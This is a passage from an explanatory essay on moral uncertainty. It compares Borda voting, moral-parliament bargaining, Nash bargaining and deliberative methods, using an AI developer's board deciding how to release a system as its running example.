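The board can reach the same ranking without assigning any points. MacAskill and colleagues describe the rule as a tournament in which every option is compared with every other. For each pair, the board takes its credence that the first option is better and subtracts its credence that the second is better. Withholding leads each of the other two options by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, for a total of 0.40. Staged release leads full release by 0.20 and trails withholding by 0.20, for a total of 0, and full release gets −0.40. The board adds and subtracts only credences, which already share a scale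 because they are all degrees of its own belief.

This answers van de Poel's objection as he states it, since the calculation does not measure how much value is at stake on any theory. But the board still needs a reason to add the margins. Adding them lets a large victory over one option make up for a narrow defeat by another, which is how the near-copy lifts staged release above withholding.

Tarsney (2017) argues in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that Borda counting is arbitrary unless the rankings conceal real differences in value, which a truly ordinal theory does not have. He objects that the rule treats all steps in a ranking as equal, even though such a theory does not define their size.

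MacAskill and colleagues can reply that they derive the Borda rule from conditions that mention only rankings and credences. One is that raising the credence in a theory must never make the result worse by that theory's standards. Another, called Cancellation, is that if the two options in every pair are equally likely to be the better one, all the options tie. Only the Borda rule satisfies these two conditions along with some further ones.

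Cancellation is open to doubt, however. If the credence in the present-welfare view were exactly 0.50, all three options in the release case would tie, so the board would have no more reason to choose a staged release than to toss a coin between full release and withholding. Many people would prefer the staged release. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this preference is a kind of risk aversion, and that anyone who is neutral about risk when theories provide scores should also be neutral when they provide only rankings. But being neutral about risk means giving equal weight to equal gains and losses, and a ranking does not show which gains and losses are equal. Tarsney's objection therefore applies to this defense too.

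Tarsney prefers a pairwise rule called the uncovered set. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The rule eliminates covered options and permits the rest. In the release case, it selects withholding whether or not the near-copy is included. Among the four plans that form a cycle, it eliminates only D, which ranks below A on every theory, and permits A, B and C. Tarsney holds that the rule mostly avoids the objection about changes in credence that is raised against pairwise rules. It suits a board that wants to rule out bad options without reading more into the rankings than they contain, but the board will sometimes need another way to choose among the options that remain.

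When only some theories provide scores, an organization could combine the comparable theories first and then let the result vote against the ordinal ones. MacAskill and colleagues show that under this procedure, an option can win because the decision-maker loses credence in a theory that supports it. Suppose an ordinal theory with a credence of 4/9 ranks A above B above C. One comparable theory, with a credence of 2/9, gives A, B and C scores of 20, 10 and 0, and another, with a credence of 3/9, gives them 0, 10 and 20. Together the comparable theories favor C, so C wins the vote by 5/9 to 4/9. If the decision-maker then loses all credence in the first comparable theory, which ranks A highest, A wins by 4/7 to 3/7. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend adding all the theories in a single step, after adjusting the scores and the Borda points to have the same spread.

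### Voting rules in software

Ecoffet and Lehman tested voting rules in 2020 using reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent moved around small grids modeled on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley was heading for a group of people, and the agent could do nothing, divert the trolley toward someone else or, in some versions, push a large man in front of it. The utilitarian theory counted every harm, while the deontological theory counted only harms the agent caused and treated pushing the man as worse than diverting the trolley.

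Ecoffet and Lehman wanted a theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the size of its scores, a principle they call proportional say. They tried two ways of achieving it. In Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and the votes count in proportion to credence. A separate learning program for each theory works out how to spend that budget to the theory's best advantage. In variance voting, the agent divides each theory's scores by a measure of their spread, weights them by credence and adds them, so tactical voting is impossible.

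In the basic trolley problem, the Nash agent followed whichever theory had more credence, no matter how many people were on the track, because both programs cast all their votes every time. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and did not know how many people the second would endanger, it sometimes saved votes for the second, so the number of people began to matter. The variance agent considered the number of people even in a single problem.

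Another version offered diverting the trolley as a compromise. Pushing the man would harm one person, diverting the trolley would harm two, and doing nothing would harm a larger group. Apart from minor artifacts of training, the Nash agent diverted the trolley only if it had trained without knowing which theory it would be voting against, and then only occasionally. The variance agent diverted the trolley whenever the two theories had similar credences.

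The variance agent did worse in a third version, which added a "doomsday" action that would harm a very large number of people. Neither theory ever favored this action, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. The new option increased the spread of the utilitarian scores more than that of the deontological ones, so dividing by the spread weakened the utilitarian vote on every other option. The Nash agent's behavior did not change. The Borda rule would also be unaffected by an option that every theory ranks last, because such an option would add one point to each of the others.

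These experiments show how the rules behave, but not whether such agents would act well. The worlds were tiny, there were only two main theories, and the researchers chose the scores and credences themselves. Training was also unstable in places, especially under Nash voting. Ecoffet and Lehman did not pick a best method, and suggested that it may depend on the theories and the setting.

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) examine what makes a reinforcement-learning agent's behavior moral at all. They do not discuss voting, but this question comes before it. They argue that an agent needs a distinct moral reward before anyone can classify its actions as morally right or wrong, and that a single reward number represents several different reasons poorly. Someone who saves a drowning child instead of keeping a promise to meet a friend does the right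 thing, but the promise is still a reason and explains why they owe the friend an apology. A single total does not preserve that information, so Knoks and Slavkovik favor designs that can explain an overall verdict by the reasons for and against it.

By this standard, Ecoffet and Lehman's agents improve on a program with one combined reward, because they keep a separate score for each theory. But each theory's score is still a single number. The deontological theory scores pushing the man at −4, and a reader can't tell from that whether the objection is to the harm itself or to using a person as a means. A release board that published only its Borda totals would also leave out its reasons. A patient could see from the figures 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 that withholding won, but not why the bystanders' lack of consent mattered more than a treatment.

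## Letting the theories bargain

The voting rules use only each theory's ranking. Members of a real parliament also make deals before they vote, giving way on matters they care little about in return for support on matters they care about more. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) proposed that a person who is unsure about ethics should do what an imaginary parliament of this kind would decide. He later suggested that the person-affecting view could be one caucus in this "moral parliament". Other philosophers have since replaced the parliament's debates with a formula from bargaining theory. The formula's result depends heavily on what happens if the bargaining fails.

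### The moral parliament

In Bostrom's model, each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. His example is a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The parliament would mostly pursue the person's own satisfaction, but the utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on everyday matters in exchange for getting their way on the issue they consider most important. The person might donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly.

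An ordinary majority vote would prevent such deals, because 90 egoists out of 100 delegates could win without anyone else's help. Bostrom and his collaborator Toby Ord therefore proposed that the delegates believe a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The parliament actually always takes the option with the most votes. Small groups then have something to bargain with, and the person never has to act on an unlucky draw. Bostrom called the model a metaphor that was "a bit under-determined" and not exactly correct, but he thought it was roughly right.

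*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea with an example about dinner. Kira has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare counts, 30% in one that also counts vertebrates such as pigs, 10% in one that counts all animals, including clams, and 20% in one that prohibits pork. The theory she has most credence in recommends pork pie, while the option most likely to be permissible is linguine with clams. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on lentil curry. Few delegates would choose it first, but none would strongly object to it, and each group would accept it to keep the dish it most dislikes out of the lottery.

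In the release case, a parliament of 100 would have 40 present-welfare delegates, 35 risk-rights delegates and 25 long-term delegates. Under majority rule, the risk-rights and long-term delegates could withhold the system with 60 votes and would have no reason to bargain. They have a reason if they expect a lottery weighted by votes. Without a deal, full release has a 40% chance and withholding a 60% chance, so the expected score is 40 on the present-welfare view and 60 on each of the others. If the present-welfare and long-term delegates agree to vote for staged release, it gets 65 votes, and the expected score rises to 52 on the present-welfare view and 80.5 on the long-term view. It also rises from 60 to 74 on the risk-rights view, though the risk-rights delegates still vote to withhold. The parliament then adopts staged release because it has the most votes.

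Other deals would also benefit everyone, and the model does not determine which one the delegates would reach. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They also acknowledge that its decisions, like those made by pairwise voting, can form a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

### The Nash bargaining solution

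Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, made one version of the idea exact. They set voting aside and treated the theories as parties to a negotiation, using a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. In the notation used earlier for MEC, the organization chooses the option *A* that maximizes

(*CW*₁(*A*) − *d*₁)^*C*₁ × (*CW*₂(*A*) − *d*₂)^*C*₂ × … × (*CW*ₙ(*A*) − *d*ₙ)^*C*ₙ,

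where the sign ^ means "raised to the power of". The number *d*₁ is theory 1's score for the disagreement point, which is what each theory is taken to get if no bargain is struck. Each bracket is therefore one theory's gain from the bargain. The power is the credence in that theory. If the credence is 0.4, a 1% increase in the theory's gain raises the whole product by about 0.4%. An option that leaves any theory below its disagreement score is ruled out.

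The options include lotteries, and a lottery's score on a theory is the average score of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The method therefore needs cardinal theories, as MEC does, but they do not have to share a scale. Multiplying all the long-term scores by ten, including the score for the disagreement point, would change every option's product by the same factor, so the same option would win. Enormous stakes therefore give a theory no extra influence, which removes the usual cause of fanaticism.

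Multiplying the gains also avoids the problem My Favorite Theory had with how theories are counted. When the staff split the present-welfare view into two positions with a credence of 0.20 each, a gain of 80 on both contributes 80^0.20 × 80^0.20 = 80^0.40, the same as the undivided view.

### Where the bargaining starts

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points but don't settle on one. The table shows each view's score at four of these points in the release case, and the bargain that results from each.

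| If the views fail to agree | Present-welfare | Risk-rights | Long-term | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each view gets its worst score | 0 | 0 | 0 | Staged release |
| A lottery chooses which view decides | 40 | 60 | 60 | About 73% staged release, 27% withhold |
| The developer withholds | 0 | 100 | 100 | Withhold |
| The developer releases in full | 100 | 0 | 0 | Full release |

If each view's gains are measured from its worst score, full release gives the risk-rights and long-term views no gain, and withholding gives the present-welfare view none. Both options therefore score zero, because the gains are multiplied together. Staged release scores 80^0.40 × 60^0.35 × 70^0.25, or about 70, and no lottery over the options does better.

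In the second row, each view has a chance of deciding equal to its credence, so failure to agree means a 40% chance of full release and a 60% chance of withholding. Staged release improves on this by 40 points on the present-welfare view and 10 on the long-term view. It adds nothing on the risk-rights view, which scores 60 either way. A representative of that view would ask for some chance of withholding. If that chance is *p*, the product is

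(40 − 80*p*)^0.40 × (40*p*)^0.35 × (10 + 30*p*)^0.25,

which is largest when *p* is about 0.27. The expected scores are then about 59, 71 and 78, all well above the starting point.

If the default is to withhold, that is already the best result under the risk-rights and long-term views, and any release would be worse under both. If the default is full release, that is already the best result under the present-welfare view, and a staged release would be 20 points worse under it. The credences make no difference in either case, so with a default of withholding, even a 1% credence in the risk-rights view would block every release. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the method as somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than MEC but not immune to it, because with some disagreement points an improbable theory can determine the outcome.

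Whoever sets the default, or "disagreement point", therefore largely determines the outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat bargaining between theories as only a metaphor, so on their view there may be no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They propose choosing whichever disagreement point makes the method give satisfactory answers. This doesn't help a divided board much, because its members disagree about which answers are satisfactory.

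An organization may have a real default, unlike a person's imagined delegates. That default is full release if a product ships unless someone stops it, and withholding if the product needs a license. But a company's habits and a country's licensing laws are poor evidence about which ethical view deserves a veto. A board that wants its credences to matter has reason to start from the lottery or the worst scores, because neither gives any view its favorite option in advance. The two still lead to different decisions, and the board would have to choose between them before it knew which release it was judging.

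### Leaving a release to chance

The 73–27 lottery may not be an acceptable way for an organization to decide. If the draw favored withholding the system, patients would go without treatment because of a random number, and the developer could give them no other reason.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a related problem in an example about charity. James is torn between a theory that favors spending on poverty and one that favors spending on animal welfare. Many people in his position want to split the money. If the value on each theory rises in proportion to the amount spent, MEC gives everything to one cause unless the two tie. Bargaining from the worst scores splits the money in proportion to James's credences. But if those are 60% and 40%, the formula also treats a 60–40 split as exactly as good as a 60–40 lottery that gives everything to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that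 people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the lottery.

Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Raising a gain from 10 to 20 counts as much as raising it from 40 to 80, so the formula favors options that do reasonably well on every theory. But the formula uses only each theory's expected score, so a plan that every theory regards as a gamble between a superb result and a dreadful one can do as well as a plan that every theory regards as safe.

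If a board bargains only over definite options and excludes lotteries, the formula favors compromise far too heavily. Starting from each view's worst score, the board would choose staged release even if that option scored only 1 out of 100 on every view, because each alternative leaves at least one view with no gain. If the board allowed lotteries, a 40–60 draw between full release and withholding would easily beat staged release.

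The board can also use the parliament's trick of working out the bargain as though the lottery were real and then taking the most probable option. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, consider a similar rule, partly because they disagree about randomizing. In their example, a person has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers. One of the three finds it plausible to push him with a probability of 10%, while another finds this "wildly unattractive". They defend taking the most probable option because a theory of moral uncertainty is meant to give an uncertain person a definite plan.

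In the release case, this rule selects staged release. But all the risk-rights view gained by bargaining was the 27% chance of withholding. Once the board removes that chance, the view's score falls from 71 back to 60. Newberry and Ord point out that members of a real parliament, unlike imaginary delegates, would eventually notice the deception. Employees who hold the risk-rights view would notice too, and would have less reason to compromise next time.

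### Extra options, separate decisions and stakes

Bargaining is harder to manipulate than Borda voting by adding options. The near-copy of staged release that changed the Borda result does not affect the bargain, because it changes neither the views' worst scores nor their favorite options. An extra option matters only if it becomes part of the bargain or moves the disagreement point.

A manager can, however, exploit the disagreement point. Suppose the manager adds the option of a release without any safeguards, which scores 90 on the present-welfare view and −500 on each of the others. Every view ranks this option below full release. But if the bargaining starts from each view's worst score, the risk-rights and long-term views start from −500. Full release then beats staged release by about 263 to 258, because the extra 60 or 70 points those two views get from staged release are small relative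 to a gain of more than 500.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that is worse than some other option on every theory when working out the worst scores. They note that MEC has the same weakness if it normalizes the theories' scores by their spread, and that it can be fixed the same way, so they consider the two methods roughly equal on this point. But the remedy doesn't always work for either method. If the reckless release scored 101 on the present-welfare view, it would be the best option on that view, so it would again be included when working out the scores.

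Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a more serious problem is that the result depends on how many decisions the theories bargain over at once. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories. On the utilitarian theory, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. On the commonsense theory, letting two die is much better than killing one, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. If Jenny applies the formula to each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, which has an expected score of 0 on both theories. If she applies it to both decisions together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction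 risk, which scores 9 out of 10 on both theories.

MEC gives the same advice whether the two issues are decided together or separately, as long as the theories treat them as separable. Nobody can bargain over every choice of a lifetime at once, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider any smaller grouping arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both matters at once, so on their view she should. A board could likewise settle the terms of a release and its safety budget in one meeting, though it could not settle every future release. Whoever writes the agenda would still have some power, because they could put the two items in separate meetings.

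Jenny's case also shows how bargaining can respond to stakes without comparing them across theories. The formula takes into account how much a choice matters relative to other choices on the same theory, but not whether it matters more on one theory than on another. Each theory's concessions can therefore fall on the choices that matter less by its own standards. With only two options, there is nothing to trade. If the developer could only release in full or withhold, and each theory started from its worst score, the bargain would be a 40–60 lottery however good or bad the two options were.

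Adding a compromise option can change this. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, the option each theory ranks highest scores 1 on that theory and 0 on the other, while a compromise scores 0.7 on both. If bargaining starts from a score of 0 for each theory, the compromise wins when credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

The 2019 draft tentatively concludes that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC, the one with normalized scores. Its main reasons are the indifference between compromises and lotteries, and the problem of separate decisions. The abstract of a 2023 working paper by Cotton-Barratt and Greaves reaches the same conclusion. However, they leave open which approach is superior in the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the published article as saying that bargaining is "not obviously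 superior" to MEC, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

### Dividing resources between theories

Other philosophers start from the intuition that uncertain donors should divide their money. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favors global health and 40% in one that favors future generations. Many people would divide the donations 60–40. MEC does not generally support this. If each theory considers a dollar to its own cause five times as valuable as a dollar to the other, and *h* is the percentage that goes to health, expected choiceworthiness is

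0.6 × (100 + 4*h*) + 0.4 × (500 − 4*h*) = 260 + 0.8*h*,

which is highest when health gets everything.

Nash bargaining gives the 60–40 split if value on both theories rises in proportion to spending, but often not otherwise. If value on the health theory rises only with the square root of spending, and both theories start from their worst scores, health gets about 43%. Lloyd instead proposes treating each theory as the owner of a share of the donor's resources equal to its credence. The theory's representative may spend that share as the theory recommends or trade it. Plant (2022) explores a similar picture of internal bargaining in *Wheeling and dealing*.

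Kaczmarek and colleagues combine ownership with Nash's formula. The proportional split becomes the disagreement point, and the theories' representatives depart from it only when every theory can do better. In one of their cases, a donor named Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favors paying for fertility treatment so that more people are born, and anti-natalism, which favors paying for contraception so that fewer are. Dividing her money equally would achieve nothing on either theory, because the two programs would cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories. If a full donation to nets scores 3 on each theory and the divided donation scores 0, the representatives agree to spend everything on nets.

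This approach also limits how much a demanding theory can require. A donor with a little credence in Singer's view may give away a share of their spare money equal to that credence and keep the rest. MEC might require them to give much more.

Some large funders already divide their budgets in roughly this way. Open Philanthropy, which makes grants on behalf of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, adopted a policy of "worldview diversification". It divides its credence among worldviews that combine ethical and factual positions and sets aside some resources for each. The organization now calls itself Coefficient Giving, and in a newsletter about the launch under that name, Jeremy Klemin listed worldview diversification among the concepts essential to its grantmaking. InfluenceWatch reports that Coefficient Giving and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, put their combined grants at over $4 billion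 as of February 2026.

These budgets do not follow credences exactly. Kaczmarek and colleagues call the funder's stated rationale somewhat imprecise and say only that it apparently follows the proportional idea. In 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a $1 billion commitment to the recommendations of the charity evaluator GiveWell while also expanding its work on AI and biosecurity. A funder with a growing budget can do both without revealing how it would divide a fixed sum. The practice shows that a large organization can act on several worldviews at once, but it does not show that budgets should be proportional to credences.

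### Concessions in a release decision

A release is harder to divide than a budget, because releasing a system to some people can undo much of the good of withholding it from others. Money spent on health does not usually undo the good done by money spent on future generations. Suppose the developer gave access to 40% of the intended users, to match its credence in the present-welfare view. This might deliver 40% of the benefits but 80% of the danger, since a single careless user or a single theft of the weights could cause a catastrophe. On the long-term view, the partial release would then score perhaps 20, far below the expected 60 from a lottery over which view to follow. The bystanders who remained exposed to danger would also still have no chance to consent.

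For indivisible choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore give each theory a lottery ticket in place of a share of the money. In the release case, that brings back the disagreement point behind the 73–27 bargain. A developer can still make a release more divisible by changing its terms:

- Access limits can keep the system with users who have accepted the risk, and away from uses that endanger bystanders.
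- A delay gives engineers time to find faults before anyone depends on the system, though patients wait longer.
- Spending on safety can pay for monitoring, security or a reliable way to shut the system down, with money that might otherwise have made treatment cheaper.

Each of these gives up something on the present-welfare view to gain something on the others. Suppose that tighter access, a short delay and a larger safety budget together lower staged release's present-welfare score from 80 to 70, but raise its risk-rights score from 60 to 75 and its long-term score from 70 to 80. The gains over the lottery over who decides are then 30, 15 and 20, respectively. With these numbers, the Nash solution is to choose the revised staged release with certainty, because the risk-rights score now improves on that lottery without any chance of withholding. Since concessions like these can remove the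 need to randomize, a board has good reason to look for them before it asks whether randomizing is acceptable.

The best concessions sacrifice little by one view's standards and achieve much by another's. For example, if most of the benefit to living people comes from hospitals, the developer can promise never to publish the model's weights. That would sacrifice little on the present-welfare view and achieve much on the long-term view. Bostrom's utilitarian delegates made a trade of this kind when they conceded everyday matters in return for funding for research on catastrophic risks.

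Such a trade depends on the developer keeping its side of the bargain after the release, and the formula assumes that it will. Most of the benefits that count under the present-welfare view arrive once hospitals have the system, while the safety spending may continue for years and later managers can easily cut it. A board can make the spending more likely to continue by setting the money aside beforehand or by letting an outside body suspend access if the spending stops.

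### Sums and products in an experiment

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt and their critics mostly test these rules against their own intuitions about a few cases. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested the rules against the intuitions of a larger group. They asked US adults to imagine that a local health department wanted opinions on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups differently. Depending on the scenario, the proposals shortened waiting times or journeys, lengthened lives or reduced the cost of a medical visit. Participants chose the "best compromise".

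In one scenario, a proposal saved one group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another saved every group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the equal one has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201. Of 19,657 scenarios in which every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, sums and products disagreed in only 162, so Moore and colleagues concentrated on such cases. Some participants also saw charts that displayed the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both.

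When the methods disagreed, people strongly preferred the product. Without charts, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum, while random guessing would have given each about 72. With charts, between 145 and 165 answers matched the product, and it won even when the only chart was designed to display the sum. The product also beat a rule based only on the worst-off group and a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality. The charts may have helped mainly by making the task easier to understand, since without them participants often missed the answer that both methods gave.

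This is evidence that many people prefer a compromise that benefits every group to a larger total that leaves someone with almost nothing. The word "compromise" may have encouraged that preference. The participants were also dividing benefits among people, and someone who thinks each group deserves a fair share need not think the same of each ethical theory, since nobody suffers merely because a false theory gets nothing.

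The experiment also left out what makes bargaining difficult in the release case. Every group's benefits came in the same units, no proposal carried a risk of catastrophe, and every group started from roughly nothing. From such a start, adding the benefits and multiplying them both lead to staged release. Participants did not have to say what should happen if the groups failed to agree, and that choice moves the bargain from staged release to withholding or full release.

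## Weighing reasons by judgment and the problem of ad hoc blending

Averaging, voting and bargaining can turn the same credences into different decisions. Van de Poel uses his lockdown decision to show how widely the results can vary. Its social justice theory gives special weight to the most vulnerable, and its libertarian theory allows limits on freedom only when danger is imminent. He gives the options these scores:

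| Theory | Credence | No lockdown | Partial lockdown | Full lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.3 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Social justice | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Libertarian | 0.2 | 60 | 5 | 0 |

He then applies six rules. The next table compares his results with what the same rules select in the release case. One of the rules, maximin, selects the option whose lowest score across the theories is highest.

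| Rule | Lockdown | Release case |
|---|---|---|
| MEC | Full lockdown | Staged release |
| Borda rule | Partial lockdown | Withhold |
| My Favorite Theory | Full lockdown | Full release |
| Pairwise majority | Partial lockdown | Withhold |
| Most likely to be permissible | No lockdown or full lockdown | Staged release or withhold, depending on the threshold |
| Maximin | No lockdown | Staged release |

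In both cases, each of the three options wins under at least one rule. The lockdown results conflict partly because the social justice theory has a credence of exactly 0.5, which produces ties. Full lockdown ties with both alternatives in the pairwise contests, so it is also unbeaten, although van de Poel's table lists only partial lockdown. Moving one point of credence from the utilitarian theory to the social justice theory would make four of the six rules select full lockdown. The disagreement doesn't prove that all six rules are wrong, since one could be right. Van de Poel remarks that the comparison might mean MEC is not so bad after all. His main argument against MEC concerns how an organization explains its decisions.

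### Explaining a decision by its reasons

Van de Poel asks decision-makers for what he calls weak justifiability, which means they should be able to cite the moral reasons behind a decision and say why they believe those reasons, on balance, support it. He does not expect them to prove that their choice was objectively right, because nobody can do that under uncertainty. A government that followed a single framework could justify its decision by saying, for example, that the people at risk had consented, but one that used MEC could only report that a full lockdown had the highest total and add, "You can calculate it for yourself." Van de Poel finds this technocratic and unconvincing for such an important decision.

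A release board that used MEC could explain its decision somewhat more fully. Staged release scores 70.5 in the release case, with 32 points from the present-welfare view, 21 from the risk-rights view and 17.5 from the long-term view. The board could explain, in moral terms anyone can understand, that a staged release gives patients most of the benefits, exposes bystanders to less danger, and lets the developer withdraw the system if it behaves badly.

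Van de Poel accepts that weighing reasons against each other can justify a decision. But he objects that MEC multiplies the weight of a reason by the credence in a theory, which hides how much the reason itself counted. For example, a view with a credence of 0.35 that scores an option at 60 adds 21 points, and so does a view with a credence of 0.70 that scores it at 30. If a bystander asked why her lack of consent did not stop the release, she could not tell from the total whether the board thought her objection was weak or doubted the theory behind it.

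Publishing the whole table would solve part of this problem, because it lists credences and scores separately. The bystander might still object that the board's doubts about ethics do not answer her complaint. But people accept such explanations when the doubt is about facts. Jill can tell her patient that she chose drug A because one of the others might have killed him, and a board can similarly say that it decided against a full release because releasing the system fully might have been gravely wrong.

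Van de Poel rejects two replies in defense of MEC. The first is that following a good procedure is enough to justify a decision, as when people accept an election result without knowing the voters' reasons. He answers that elections have a democratic authority that one decision-maker's credences lack. The second is that MEC makes the right decision more likely, which matters more than being able to explain the decision. He answers that anyone who doubts that theories share a scale will also doubt that MEC does this, and that giving up justification would be worthwhile only if no other method took moral uncertainty seriously. This last point depends on whether his own alternative works.

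### Reflective equilibrium and hypothetical retrospection

According to van de Poel, the formulas share two mistaken assumptions. One is that each theory ranks the options by itself, and doubt about the theories enters only afterward. The other is that exactly one theory is right, so credences can express all moral uncertainty. He thinks theories may instead complement each other by drawing attention to different reasons that may all matter to the same decision.

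He also describes moral uncertainty that credences do not capture well. A board may be unsure how to frame the problem, for instance whether giving a system to hospitals counts as imposing a risk on bystanders, and so doubt which theories are relevant rather than which are true. Uncertainty can also create new reasons, such as reasons to take extra precautions or choose a plan that can be changed later. MEC can account for some of this because it can put a value on waiting for a better answer, but only after someone has framed the choice.

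Van de Poel proposes deliberation that aims at coherence, for example through reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls introduced. Beauchamp's *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* describes how people using this method start from the moral judgments they are most confident in and believe to be least biased, such as that racial discrimination is wrong. They then look for principles that fit these judgments, and revise the judgments and principles until they support each other.

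A release board might begin with the firm judgments that a hospital may test a new system on patients who have agreed to it and that a company may not secretly test a dangerous one on the public. The principle that nobody may impose a grave risk without consent fits both. But it might also forbid a well-run chemical plant that makes essential medicines near a town, which the board considers acceptable. The board could then narrow the principle to allow such risks when they are very small and the people exposed share in the benefits. It would then have to ask whether it could accept what the narrower principle implies for the AI system.

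For decisions about risk, van de Poel also suggests Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection. The decision-maker imagines looking back after each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was acceptable, given what they knew when they made it. Hansson's example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. Someone who tossed the coin and lost could still defend the choice, because an even chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple. Hansson judges every outcome by the decision-maker's present values, but van de Poel would judge each outcome by several ethical theories and try to avoid any that is unacceptable on a credible one.

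In the release case, if the board withheld the system, patients would die for lack of treatment, which would be hard to accept in hindsight on the present-welfare view. A full release would be unacceptable on the risk-rights view even if nothing went wrong, because it would have exposed people to danger without their consent. That leaves staged release, which the board would also have to defend if a catastrophe followed. It could point out that the vetted users had agreed, that it had monitored the system, and that the chance of disaster had seemed small.

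The method does not supply a standard for judging whether this defense is good enough. A small change in the standard can change the answer, as it can with the rule that selects the option most likely to be permissible. Staged release passes on all three views at a threshold of 60, but no option does at 65. Van de Poel acknowledges that the method may leave no acceptable option, or several. If there is none, he suggests not taking the risk or, if a decision is unavoidable, looking for the least unacceptable outcome. But not taking the risk means withholding the system, which is the worst option on the present-welfare view.

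The method also leaves open which theories are credible enough to count. Van de Poel faults maximin for ignoring credences, which lets a libertarian theory with a credence of only 0.2 decide the lockdown case. But his own suggestion gives every credible theory a similar veto. If the board counted an absolute version of the risk-rights view as credible, that view would block a staged release, as it would under MEC. Reflective equilibrium has a related gap, because two boards could start from different judgments and reach different sets of principles, each coherent. Van de Poel says he has not worked out a complete alternative, and he allows that formulas may help once deliberation has narrowed the options.

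*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) implements the method in software and illustrates it with an automated library. The program combines a consequentialist theory with a deontological one that strictly forbids certain actions. The researchers present it as a way for machines to explain their decisions. But someone still has to specify which actions the deontological theory forbids, and much of the board's disagreement in the release case is about exactly that.

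### Three practices called blending

An organization that rejects formulas may say that it "blends" ethical frameworks. The word covers three practices:

- Principled pluralism holds that several basic duties are all genuine and that none of them always comes first. This is an ethical theory in its own right.
- Deliberation, such as van de Poel's, is a procedure for reaching a decision. People can take part in it without agreeing on an ethical theory.
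- Ad hoc blending mixes frameworks case by case, with weights or selections that no prior rule fixes.

A pluralist board, a deliberating board and a board that blends theories ad hoc might all choose a staged release. When the next system arrives, the pluralist board keeps the same list of duties and the deliberating board keeps the same procedure, but the ad hoc board isn't bound by anything it did before.

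The British philosopher W. D. Ross, the best-known pluralist, argued that people have many duties, such as keeping promises, repaying kindness and not injuring others. He held that each duty is binding unless a weightier one overrides it in the circumstances. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress took a similar approach in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. They group the norms of medical ethics under four principles: respect for people's own decisions, not causing harm, doing good, and distributing benefits and burdens fairly.

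General principles like these seldom settle a case until someone makes them more precise, a step Beauchamp calls specification. For example, a doctor who also runs a medical study owes care to present patients and useful knowledge to future ones. One specification would forbid doctors to enroll their own patients in their research. If that prevented valuable studies, another would let doctors enroll their patients only after telling them about both roles and any conflict between the two. Either rule would apply to other doctors as well.

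### Principlism and its critics

Beauchamp and Childress's approach is now known as principlism. According to Annoni (2026) in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert coined the term in 1990 to criticize the use of principles as a substitute for moral theory. They argued that Mill's principle of utility guides action because it sums up a whole theory, which people can consult when the principle is unclear. In their view, the four principles have no such theory behind them and only list things to consider. In a later book with Charles Culver, they concluded that the principles "provide a guide only when no guide is needed."

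Clouser and Gert also warned of an "anthology syndrome", in which doctors learn a little of Kant, Mill and Rawls and then use whichever appeals most in the case at hand. They did not think specification would help, because two people can specify the same principles differently and reach opposite conclusions, and neither can show that the other made a mistake. The method is then better suited to defending a decision already made than to making one.

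The third criticism from Gert and his colleagues was that the principle of doing good mixes moral rules with moral ideals. In Gert's account, rules forbid causing harm and bind everyone, while ideals encourage people to prevent harm but do not usually require it. If this criticism is right, a developer that exposes bystanders to danger breaks a rule, while one that withholds a useful system usually only falls short of an ideal, which would favor withholding it. Beauchamp and Childress replied that ordinary morality does require some acts of help, and pointed out that Gert himself accepts a duty to help a child who collapses in your arms.

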